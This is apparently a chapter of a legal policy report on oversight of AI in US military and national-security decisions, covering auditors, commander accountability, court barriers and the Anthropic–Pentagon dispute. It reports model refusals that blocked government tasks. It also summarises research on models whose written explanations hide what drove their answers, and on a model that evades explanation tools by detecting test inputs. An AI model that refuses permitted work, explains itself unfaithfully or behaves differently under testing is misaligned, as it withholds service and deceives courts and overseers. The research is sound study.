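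Congress could require the office to certify any software that recommends targets before the Pentagon uses it, as Kelly's bill does for unsupervised weapons. A shortage of testers would then delay the software, which would give the Pentagon a reason to hire more. The shortage would also put the remaining testers under pressure to approve systems quickly, so the law should require them to send Congress their raw results along with the certificate.

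### Inspectors general and auditors

An inspector general can demand an agency's documents and interview its staff, so the office is well suited to checking decision records after a campaign. The Pentagon's inspector general has well over a thousand staff. But the defence secretary can stop an audit that requires access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, if the secretary considers this necessary for national security and explains the decision to Congress. The CIA's director has a similar power.

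In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate anyone, reasoning that Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. The Pentagon inspector general's office still published a finding in December 2025 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department rules by sending details of planned strikes in Yemen from a personal phone. That is good evidence that the staff could still investigate the secretary, but the president can dismiss the inspector general who leads them on 30 days' notice to Congress.

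The Government Accountability Office is better protected because it belongs to Congress. The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. House appropriators tried in 2025 to cut its budget by almost half, but Congress kept it at about $812 million. Gene Dodaro's term as head ended that December, which allowed Trump to nominate a successor.

The office's main weakness is its limited access to intelligence. Intelligence agencies can withhold material about sources, methods and covert action, and the president can prevent the office from suing for some of it. The office could therefore audit how the Pentagon tests Maven much more easily than how the CIA ranks suspects for drone strikes. Congress could give the office the same access to intelligence agencies' AI test results as it has to the Pentagon's, because test results reveal less about sources than the intelligence does.

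An audit can be small. If 5% of a campaign's records contained data too old to rely on, an inspector who picked 100 records at random would find five on average, and would have less than a 1% chance of finding none. Even an office with reduced staff could check that many, but the inspector, not the agency, would have to choose the sample.

### A privacy board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes, so it could examine an algorithm that puts people on a watch list. It has no clear role in reviewing the choice of targets in a war against another country. The board needs three of its five members for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one Republican. A judge held that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

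At the end of 2025 the board still had only one member. Its staff could continue existing projects, but without a quorum the board could not start new ones or issue reports in its own name. Until it regains a quorum, a statute that relied on it to inspect AI would achieve very little. Congress could reduce the damage from future removals by letting the staff begin reviews and obtain documents while seats are empty.

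### Lawyers and whistleblowers

Agency lawyers could refuse to clear software that nobody has tested in the relevant region, or a target file with no recent confirmation. But their superiors can dismiss or overrule them. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers to act as roadblocks. Later that year the senior lawyer at the command responsible for strikes on suspected drug boats reportedly doubted that the strikes were lawful, and higher officials overruled that view. A rule sending lawyers' written objections to the inspector general would at least keep a record of them outside the chain of command.

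Operators and engineers may know about a fault months before any inspector does. Federal law already forbids reprisals against service members who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. Intelligence staff with an "urgent concern" normally go to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.

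The procedure broke down in 2019, when the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The committees found out because the inspector general told them it existed. Trump dismissed that inspector general the following year. In September 2025 Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would end anonymous complaints, a change that may deter people who fear for their careers from reporting problems.

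Existing protections also fit AI errors poorly, because an analyst who notices that software keeps labelling clinics as depots may not be able to point to a broken law or gross mismanagement. Kelly's bill fills this gap for operators by covering concerns that a system is unreliable or that its controls and displays are inadequate. Congress should extend that protection to the contractors who build and adjust the software, since they may be the only people who understand the fault.

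### The commander who answers for a strike

Schiff's bill would require the Pentagon to identify a "designated commander" who is accountable under military and international law for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed. Gillibrand's bill would allow either one accountable person or a chain of them. Section 1653 of the Senate draft would require regulations that keep the use of force under a clear and accountable chain of command, according to Just Security.

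If a commander is named, investigators know whom to question first, but that does not make the commander guilty, because serious military crimes require personal fault. The most likely charge after a careless strike is dereliction of duty. Prosecutors must prove that an officer had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, either on purpose or through neglect. A commander who ignored a warning that a file was two years old could face that charge. One who followed procedure and relied on well-tested software probably could not, because the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available at the time, and the defence would cite the software's high score as part of that information.

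The doctrine of command responsibility fits AI errors badly. It holds superiors responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Software cannot commit a crime, so its mistake alone does not make a commander responsible under the doctrine. Congress could instead require commanders to use a system only in the conditions for which testers approved it, give reviewers enough time, and stop using the system after a credible warning. Breaking one of these duties would be dereliction even if nobody could explain the software's output.

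Critics fear that a named commander will take the blame for faults that no one could have seen. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way the nearest person absorbs the blame and protects the system, as the front of a car absorbs an impact. The *McCain* collision supports the concern. The design of the ship's controls contributed to the crash, but the captain pleaded guilty to dereliction. The Navy dropped the homicide charge against him.

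Mistaken air strikes have usually had the opposite result. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its personnel but brought no criminal charges. A drone strike in Kabul in 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Investigators attributed both strikes to a series of errors by several people. AI would add engineers and testers to the people whose errors could contribute to a strike, so the greater danger is probably that no one is held responsible.

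Schiff's definition could make this worse, because the designated commander is the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. That could be a general who never saw the target and is accountable for thousands of strikes. Few prosecutors would try to prove that such a person was negligent in a strike on one building.

Congress could assign responsibility according to what each person could control. Gillibrand's bill offers a basis for this because it requires the accountable person to have training, access to relevant information and the practical ability to stop the system. If the department failed to provide these, responsibility should move up to the official who approved the software. In the invented record, Major A should answer for not opening the database entry, unless Colonel B had allowed only 74 seconds for each site. Someone else decided that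 the software would hide any label scoring below 0.10, and the record should name that person too.

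## Bringing a challenge to court

A judge with a full decision record could find out how an agency decided to put someone on a list or bomb a house. But the agency only has to produce its evidence if somebody sues and the case survives the government's early attempts to have it dismissed. Many lawsuits over national security decisions fail at that stage, for reasons that have little to do with whether the agency was right.

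The leading cases are older than today's AI, but two of them concern strikes or lists that may have relied on software that searched metadata, such as records of who called whom and where their phones went.

### Finding out that software was involved

Few people ever see a document showing that a government program has identified them as a potential terrorist. Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist who had interviewed Osama bin Laden, was an exception. A document posted online about SKYNET, an American program that searched metadata for potential terrorists, named him as one. He sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Zaidan v. Trump*.

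Relatives of people killed in strikes usually have less to go on. In August 2012, missiles killed an imam and a policeman in the Yemeni village of Khashamir as they met three strangers. The imam had preached against al-Qaeda five days earlier. The family believes this was an American "signature strike", an attack on unidentified people whose behaviour looks suspicious. A Yemeni security official offered them $100,000 and said it came from the US government, but took that back when a relative asked for it in writing, according to the family's complaint in the D.C. Circuit's *Bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017). (The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington.)

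AI gives the government and its suppliers more information to withhold. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Guariglia (2026) warned that companies' trade secrets now combine with government secrecy to keep training data from plaintiffs. Sometimes the agency does not have the evidence either. Citing a government audit, Patel (2023) reported in *AI Insight Forum* that the FBI's facial recognition system returned up to 50 possible matches per search, but the bureau did not test how often it matched the wrong person because it considered the results only leads. A traveller who came under suspicion through such a lead would have no error rate to show a judge.

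### Standing

A plaintiff needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Zaidan lost on this point in 2018. The judge accepted that SKYNET had listed him but saw nothing to suggest that people on that list were also on a "kill list" of approved targets.

Zaidan's co-plaintiff, Bilal Abdul Kareem, was an American journalist who had narrowly survived five air strikes in Syria in three months. The same judge found it plausible that the United States was trying to kill him. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Kareem v. Haspel* (2021), noting that several countries were fighting in the area, that Syria's government had a record of killing journalists, and that other people had been near every explosion. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

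The judges had good reason to suspect Syria. But their ruling makes it almost impossible for anyone in Kareem's position to bring a challenge, because only the government knows who is on the list and it will not say.

A relative may not be able to sue on a living target's behalf. In *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama* (2010), a father asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, an American citizen in Yemen whom officials linked to al-Qaeda. Judge John Bates held that the father could not sue for Anwar, reasoning that Anwar could have gone to an American embassy or emailed a lawyer, and had shown no wish to use American courts. An American drone killed Anwar in September 2011.

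Standing is much easier to establish when officials have told the person about the decision. FBI agents told Yonas Fikre, an American visiting Sudan, that he was on the No Fly List, and offered to help him get off it if he informed on members of his mosque. He refused and later sued. The government then removed him from the list and argued that the case was over.

In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let Fikre's lawsuit over the No Fly List continue. The government had promised not to put him back on the list based on "currently available information", but this did not rule out relisting him for similar conduct later. *Supreme Court rules no fly list dispute can go forward* (Howe, 2024) highlights the Court's description of the government's burden as "formidable". The ruling could matter more as agencies adopt AI, because an updated model might flag someone again soon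 after an official had cleared them.

### A right to sue

Nobody can sue the federal government unless Congress has consented. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets people ask a court to overturn an agency's decision, but not to award damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows damages for negligence but excludes claims arising from wartime combat or injuries suffered abroad. Plaintiffs can also try suing officials personally for violating the Constitution, but the Supreme Court has not approved a new kind of constitutional claim for damages since 1980.

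The al-Aulaqi family lost their second lawsuit, filed after the strike, because of that last rule. The judge ruled in 2014 that a court could hear a claim that officials had killed Americans without due process, but that no law entitled the family to damages.

### Political questions

Under the political question doctrine, courts leave some decisions entirely to Congress and the president. The modern rule on air strikes comes from a lawsuit over a 1998 missile attack on a factory in Sudan. American officials linked the factory to chemical weapons, while its owners said it made medicine. The D.C. Circuit (2010) dismissed the owners' suit, holding that judges cannot decide whether an attack was wise or mistaken, but can decide purely legal questions, such as whether the government had authority to act.

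The Khashamir family's case failed under that rule. They argued that the strike was unnecessary because soldiers could have stopped the three strangers at a checkpoint. The D.C. Circuit saw this as a request to second-guess a military decision, and added that Congress cannot make such a question reviewable just by providing for judicial review in a statute.

Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote that opinion and a separate one criticising the doctrine. She thought it made sense for a rare response to a single threat, but not for a procedure that the government would repeat hundreds or thousands of times. Her objection is stronger when software recommends a thousand targets a day.

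Judges in other countries have gone further. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the army may target suspected terrorists only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and required an independent investigation after each such attack.

American courts are more willing to review national security decisions when the law sets a specific test. The law on designating foreign terrorist organisations, for example, requires the secretary of state to find that a group is foreign, engages in terrorism and threatens Americans or national security. Judges review the first two findings but not the third. The judge in Zaidan and Kareem's case contrasted this law with President Obama's rules for drone strikes, which described who had to meet and agree but set no test that a court could apply.

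Congress should account for this when it writes rules on human judgment. A court will not decide whether a building was worth bombing, but if a statute required a trained officer to approve the attack before launch, a court might decide whether one did, because it could check the log. A duty to use "appropriate" judgment would be much harder to enforce. Even a claim based on a precise duty might fail if the family used a missing signature to argue that the strike itself was unjustified. The judge in Kareem's case also dismissed statutory claims because they would have required an opinion on the targeting decision.

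### Military authority in the field

The APA does not cover "military authority exercised in the field in time of war". In Kareem's case the government invoked this exception in one sentence of a footnote, without naming the war. The judge was not persuaded, because Kareem was challenging a decision that officials had allegedly made in Washington. In 2003 the same court reviewed an order that troops take an anthrax vaccine, partly because the order came from the defence secretary rather than from commanders in the field.

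This reasoning has little force as precedent because the appeals court later ended the case for lack of standing, but AI makes the issue more important. Engineers in Virginia might set a model's threshold, analysts in Florida might approve its list, and a pilot over Iran might drop the bomb. Only the pilot is clearly in the field, so a court might review the decision to use an untested model even though it could not review the bombing. Congress could settle this by stating that the exclusion does not cover testing, approving or configuring software.

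### State secrets

If a case gets this far, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege. The head of the department must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim. A judge then decides whether disclosure would create a reasonable danger to national security. If so, the plaintiff cannot get the evidence, no matter how much they need it, and the case may end.

Kareem lost this way in 2019 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Kareem v. Haspel*), before the appeal on standing. He wanted to know whether he was a target, how officials had decided, and whether the strikes were American. The judge began her opinion by asking what right could be more essential than due process before the government takes a life. She dismissed the case because, after reading classified declarations in private, she concluded that answering Kareem's questions could help a target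 escape and expose intelligence sources.

The state secrets privilege can cover facts that have been widely reported. Abu Zubaydah, a Guantánamo prisoner, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. The press had reported its location for years. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the government's claim of privilege because official confirmation could damage the CIA's relations with foreign services. The Court treated confirmation by the contractors as equivalent to confirmation by the CIA. A plaintiff therefore probably could not avoid the privilege by demanding answers from the company that built a targeting model.

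*FBI v. Fazaga*, which the Court decided a day later, is the most important of these cases for anyone drafting a reform. Three Muslim men in California alleged that an FBI informant had spied on them because of their religion. A surveillance statute lets judges examine secret evidence privately to decide whether surveillance was lawful, and a lower court had held that this procedure replaced the privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, in part because the statute never mentions the privilege. So if Congress wants judges to use secret evidence instead of dismissing a case, it has to say so explicitly.

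### A traveller and a brother

Suppose an American nurse cannot board a flight because a model linked her phone to a suspect's. Suppose also that a man in Yemen loses his brother when an American missile hits the brother's taxi, which software had classified as a militant's car.

| Barrier | The nurse | The taxi driver's brother |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the AI | Can ask if she is on the No Fly List; nobody has to mention a model | Will probably never know |
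| Standing | Yes, because she cannot fly | Yes, if he can show that the missile was American |
| Right to sue | Yes, for a court order | Almost certainly none for damages |
| Political question | Unlikely to stop her | Probably fatal |
| Military exclusion | Does not apply to the FBI | Probably applies to a commander's decision in the field |
| State secrets | May hide the model and the evidence | Would probably end whatever was left |

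The nurse has a real chance, thanks to earlier plaintiffs. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon held that the No Fly List's complaints procedure was unconstitutional. The government now tells Americans whether they are on the list and sometimes gives an unclassified summary of the reasons. She would have a weaker case if the model had only caused long airport searches, because an appeals court held in 2021 that such delays do not violate a traveller's constitutional rights.

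She might also win without learning anything, if the FBI removed her name and satisfied a judge that it would not put her back.

The brother's position would be little better even if the dead man had been American, as the al-Aulaqi family found. His best hope is a voluntary payment, or an investigation by Congress or an inspector general.

### Lists, visas, sanctions and detention

Judges review detentions because the Constitution gives them a role through habeas corpus, the right to make a jailer justify holding someone. They also decide these cases after the fact, when the government already holds the person. Sanctions and terrorist designations usually come with published decisions and legal tests.

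In July 2010 the Treasury publicly sanctioned Anwar al-Aulaqi and gave its reasons, which he could have challenged in court. But at the same time, the government would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to kill him.

Visa decisions are harder to challenge in court. Courts rarely review a consul's refusal of a visa to a foreigner abroad, and federal law sharply limits review of revoked visas. People already in the United States have better options, and several have sued over automated screening.

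In spring 2025, immigration officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI database and found roughly 6,400 matches. They then cancelled thousands of students' official records, some over charges that prosecutors had dropped. Judges issued dozens of emergency orders, and within weeks the government restored the records. Although this was an ordinary database search, the case is good evidence that courts can respond quickly when officials act on a computer match without checking it. But a model that wrongly flagged only 0.5% of 1.3 million people would make 6,500 mistakes, far too many for separate lawsuits.

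Three unions brought a more direct challenge in October 2025, suing the State Department and other agencies for allegedly using AI to search visa holders' social media for views the administration dislikes. The unions argue that their members are already censoring themselves, so no individual has to prove that a model flagged them. Self-censorship may not be enough for standing, because the Supreme Court held in 2013 that people cannot create an injury by taking precautions against surveillance they merely fear. The unions' best answer is that the government has publicly threatened to revoke visas over speech, which makes their members' fear less speculative.

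In a related case that went to trial, a federal judge in Boston ruled in September 2025 that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting pro-Palestinian academics for deportation. In January 2026 he ordered protection for members of the groups that had sued. Officials testified that analysts had worked through more than 5,000 names, most of them from a private website. This testimony let the judge examine how the government had chosen people, and plaintiffs would need the same kind of evidence in a case about an AI model.

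### What Congress could change

Congress could start by requiring agencies to tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision against them. A judge could approve a delay if notice would endanger an investigation. Congress would need to define "contributed" broadly. Prosecutors must already tell defendants about evidence "derived from" certain surveillance, but they interpreted those words so narrowly that for five years they told no defendant about one major programme.

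A notice law would help the nurse but not a person on a kill list, because no government would warn that person. Patel also wants the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security to revise their complaints procedures to account for AI.

Congress should then create a right to sue when an agency breaks a specific duty, such as testing the software or having a person make the decision. The nurse could get a new decision from an official who has not seen the model's score. The brother could receive a fixed payment if no officer had approved the strike, whether or not the strike was justified. This payment rule would give courts a better chance of avoiding the political question, though the government would certainly raise it.

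The nurse's lawyer also needs to see the evidence. Lawyers with security clearances who represent Guantánamo prisoners already read secret files. They usually cannot discuss those files with their clients, which is a serious handicap when only the client can explain a suspicious phone call. Britain's special advocates, who challenge secret evidence on behalf of someone excluded from the hearing, work under a similar restriction.

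Unclassified substitutes would reduce that problem. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, which covers criminal trials, prosecutors can replace a secret document with a summary or an admission of the relevant facts. The judge must accept the replacement if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability" to mount a defence. Kareem asked for this procedure, but the judge ruled that it did not apply to civil suits. The nurse's summary might read:

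> A model connected your phone with a suspect's phone on two dates. In tests, one in five such connections was wrong. No analyst checked whether you knew the suspect.

She could then explain that the suspect had been a patient on her ward. The summary does not reveal the suspect's name or how the government obtained the phone data.

In a criminal trial, the government can drop the charges to protect a secret. It cannot drop a case in which it is the defendant, so Congress would need to set another consequence for refusing to provide a fair substitute for the secret evidence. The court could decide the disputed point in the plaintiff's favour, or order the agency to make the decision again without that evidence.

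Judges should also have to read the evidence before accepting a claim of privilege. In *United States v. Reynolds*, the 1953 case that established the modern privilege, the widows of three engineers killed in a plane crash sought the Air Force's report on the accident. The Supreme Court upheld the government's refusal without looking at the report. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment on board. A bipartisan Senate bill in 2008 would have required judges to inspect such evidence, but it did not pass.

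Judges can already appoint their own experts, but courts need a pool of engineers with security clearances and a budget to pay them. An expert could rerun the nurse's case through the model without the phone connection to see whether it still flagged her. Her own lawyer, with a security clearance, should be able to question the expert. Otherwise, the judge might defer to the expert as readily as to the agency.

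All this would require Congress to override the state secrets privilege explicitly. The government argues that the privilege comes partly from the Constitution, and the Court in *Fazaga* did not decide that question. A law that let judges control how they use secret evidence, without forcing public disclosure, would be the easiest to defend.

### Leaks, delay and judges' competence

The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case* reported the government's warning that allowing suits like Fikre's to continue could force it to reveal classified information. The risk is real, but criminal courts have managed it in terrorism and espionage trials for more than four decades. Publicly known leaks by cleared defence lawyers are rare, and the largest leaks have come from the government's own staff and contractors. Some secrets are too sensitive for any substitute,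 such as the identity of an informant whom only two people could have exposed. The agency could keep those secrets and accept losing the point they relate to.

Delay is a strong objection to reviewing a strike in advance, and even the al-Aulaqi family's lawyers conceded that judges could not review an imminent threat in real time. But reviewing a strike afterward does not slow military operations, and the FBI can keep someone off planes while a case continues, so delay is a weak reason to rule out review in those cases. The person suing suffers most from delay. Fikre was still arguing about whether his case could go ahead more than ten years after he learned he was on the No Fly List. Congress could set deadlines, perhaps 60 days for a summary of the evidence and six months for a decision.

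Judges have decided dozens of Guantánamo cases by weighing intelligence reports, although they lack military expertise and Judge Bates doubted that any court could assess how dangerous a particular suspect was. The mistake they need to find is often simple. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian student at Stanford, sued in 2006 after the police stopped her at San Francisco airport. The government repeatedly invoked state secrets. A trial in 2013 revealed that an FBI agent had misread a form and ticked the wrong boxes. He learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him, nearly nine years after he made it.

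## What judges could require the government to explain

Suppose the nurse who was kept off her flight because of an AI model gets past the barriers to suing. A judge then has to decide how much the FBI must explain. The bureau could offer a log linking her phone to a suspect's, a report on how often such links are wrong, or only an official's statement that she is a threat. Current law does not settle which is enough.

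### Review for arbitrary action

The APA requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained the test in 1983, in a case about car safety rules. An agency fails if it relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. The judge does not ask whether the decision was the best one. Under an older rule, from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the agency must defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot offer new ones in court.

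These rules could require a lot of an agency that uses AI. If the FBI never tested the model on people like the nurse, it arguably ignored an important part of the problem. If its tests showed that one in five phone links was wrong and the FBI still treated the link as conclusive, it contradicted its own evidence.

The *Chenery* rule bars an agency from defending a decision in court with reasons it did not rely on when it acted. Engineers can often explain a model's output months later, after someone sues, but nobody at the agency had that explanation in mind at the time of the decision. An agency that wants to rely on such an explanation in court should therefore generate it before it decides.

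### How far judges defer on national security

Judges apply these tests less strictly when the government cites national security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a labourer at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy refused him a security clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking. The Supreme Court held that a civil service board could not review whether the refusal was justified, because predicting who might compromise secrets is a job for experienced executive branch officials. But it added that courts are reluctant to intervene in such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". That exception lets Congress tell courts what to examine, although executive branch lawyers read *Egan* as resting on the president's own constitutional power.

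*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) went further. The Court upheld a ban on entry by many people from several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities, although President Trump had called for a ban on Muslims during his first campaign. It asked only whether the policy was plausibly related to the stated aim of better vetting. A dissenting justice objected that the government's report on the countries was only 17 pages long, and the majority answered that its length was a poor guide to its substance. If software had ranked the countries, the same test would probably have let the government avoid explaining how the software did it.

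A year later, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the Court was more suspicious. The commerce secretary wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, supposedly to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that he had decided early to add the question and then looked for a department to request it. The Court called his explanation "contrived" and sent the decision back.

The two rulings conflict when officials cite security to justify something they did for another reason. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* proposes that judges ask whether the action is an operational judgment or a legal penalty, whether the security reason fits the consequence, and whether the record supports that reason. Under this test, courts would defer to operational judgments and check penalties for pretext. That distinction is hard to apply to the No Fly List, because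 a listing reflects an intelligence judgment and also stops someone from flying. The other two questions are more useful because a judge can answer them without deciding how dangerous the person is.

However, looking for pretext will miss many AI errors, because an official who sincerely trusts a bad model has no hidden motive to uncover. The ordinary test for arbitrary action suits that case better, as long as judges don't defer to the government so much that almost any decision passes.

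### Deeks's case for letting judges shape explanations

In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ashley Deeks argued that courts can influence which explanations developers build. Engineers can explain a model in many ways but do not know which ones the law needs. When a judge rules that an explanation was inadequate for a particular purpose, agencies and vendors can design their next systems to meet the court's requirements. Deeks thought that standards developed case by case would adapt to new technology better than one detailed rule, and would let judges ask for different explanations in a criminal sentencing than in a challenge to a regulation.

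This argument is persuasive in areas with many lawsuits, such as welfare benefits. But courts issue few rulings on the merits in national security cases, so Congress would have to specify some basic explanations the government must give and let judges refine them.

The table shows what different explanations would give the nurse.

| What the agency explains | What it might tell her | Main use | What it leaves out |
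|---|---|---|---|
| The whole system | The model looks for phones that were close together, and one link in five is wrong | Deciding whether the agency should use the model at all | Why it flagged her |
| One output | Two contacts with the suspect's phone produced most of her score | Correcting a mistake about her | Whether the model is generally reliable |
| What would have changed the output | Without the second contact, it would not have flagged her | Finding out whether one doubtful fact decided the case | Whether that fact should count |

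Researchers call the last type a counterfactual explanation. An expert can produce one by changing the model's inputs and rerunning it, even if nobody understands its inner workings. This type of explanation can also reveal less about how the model was built. But a real terrorist might learn from it how to avoid detection, so in some cases only the judge and a lawyer with a security clearance should see it.

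An agency could also choose the counterfactual that makes its decision look better. The nurse's score might have fallen if she had never met the suspect, but it might also have fallen if she had attended a different mosque, and the agency would prefer to mention the first. Her lawyer or the court's expert should therefore decide which facts to vary.

### When a model explains itself

Judges have good reason to be wary of a language model's explanation of its own answer, because research casts doubt on whether such explanations are accurate. Agencies may be tempted to file them in court, since a model can write a fluent explanation of any answer it gives.

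In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%, so most explanations left out the hint's influence. The hints were artificial and both models are now old, but the design is strong because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. An agency that relies on a newer model should have to repeat the test on it.

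Other Anthropic researchers traced the calculations inside a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When it added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one, which it had not used.

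A model's explanation for rating a man as a militant could go wrong in the same way. The model might write that he had met a commander twice, which could be true, even though the name of his village produced the rating. A judge should treat the explanation as a claim to test. If an expert removes the two meetings from the model's input and the rating stays the same, the meetings alone cannot account for it.

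Many scoring systems are not language models, and engineers explain them with separate tools that vary the inputs slightly and see how the output changes. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a developer can fool two popular tools of this kind. They built a model that classified people by race but did not use race when it detected the artificial inputs that the tools use. Few vendors are likely to do this, but the court's expert should also test the model on real cases.

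People also give inaccurate accounts of why they decided something, and courts routinely rely on those accounts, but lawyers can cross-examine the official who gives one. Cross-examining a model isn't useful. Courts should instead make use of the fact that an expert can rerun a model thousands of times under different conditions, which nobody can do with a person.

### Teachers, defendants and secret scores

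Judges have already dealt with undisclosed algorithms in cases that involve no military secrets. Houston's school district rated teachers with software that compared their students' test results with predictions. The district wanted to remove most of the teachers the software rated ineffective. SAS, the private company that made the software, treated its method as a trade secret, so teachers could not check their scores. Correcting one teacher's score could also change other teachers' scores.

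In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial but did not order SAS to publish its scoring code. He reasoned that if a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with a secret algorithm that people cannot check, the right remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secret intact. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

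Congress could use the same remedy in national security cases. The FBI could keep its model secret but could not use an unverifiable score against the nurse. The comparison has limits, because a school district can observe a teacher in the classroom, while the FBI may have no other evidence about a suspect.

An explanation of the whole system can be enough to win a case. When Idaho cut some disabled people's care budgets, it at first refused to reveal the formula. A lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, forced the state to disclose it and showed, without an explanation of any individual budget, that the state had discarded most of its records as unreliable and built the formula from the rest. In 2016 a federal judge held that the programme violated due process.

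*State v. Loomis* (2016) is less encouraging. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a score from COMPAS, commercial software that predicts reoffending. The company that made it would not reveal how it weighted the factors in the score. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence but required written warnings about the software's limits. It also held that a score may not determine a sentence and that judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

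That last requirement is close to what a national security rule would need, but it is weak because a judge who has seen a high score can usually find other reasons for a long sentence. The ruling did not require judges to form a view before seeing the score, or require anyone to check whether the warnings changed their decisions.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The most prominent recent test of judicial deference arose from a contract dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those terms and could not see how the military used Claude, according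 to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

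Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

He then issued formal designations under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10, enacted in 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Section 4713 of Title 41, enacted in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or disrupt its function. Both require a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

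Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She accepted that the government deserved deference on security, then checked its reasons against its record. The entire rationale was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote after Trump and Hegseth announced their orders. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not change or shut down a model already running on military systems. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

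Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also held that it had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand, misused a law about sabotage and acted arbitrarily.

The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled for the government, two to one.

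The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from performing government tasks. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether it would work when needed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that motive did not matter because the majority read "manipulate" as simply to control skilfully. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.

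Lin had found little of significance in two similar incidents. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the operation, but before the designation Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

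The D.C. Circuit majority had a better answer to Anthropic's point that it cannot alter a deployed model. It reasoned that the Pentagon will need new versions, which Anthropic trains. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as writing that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber".

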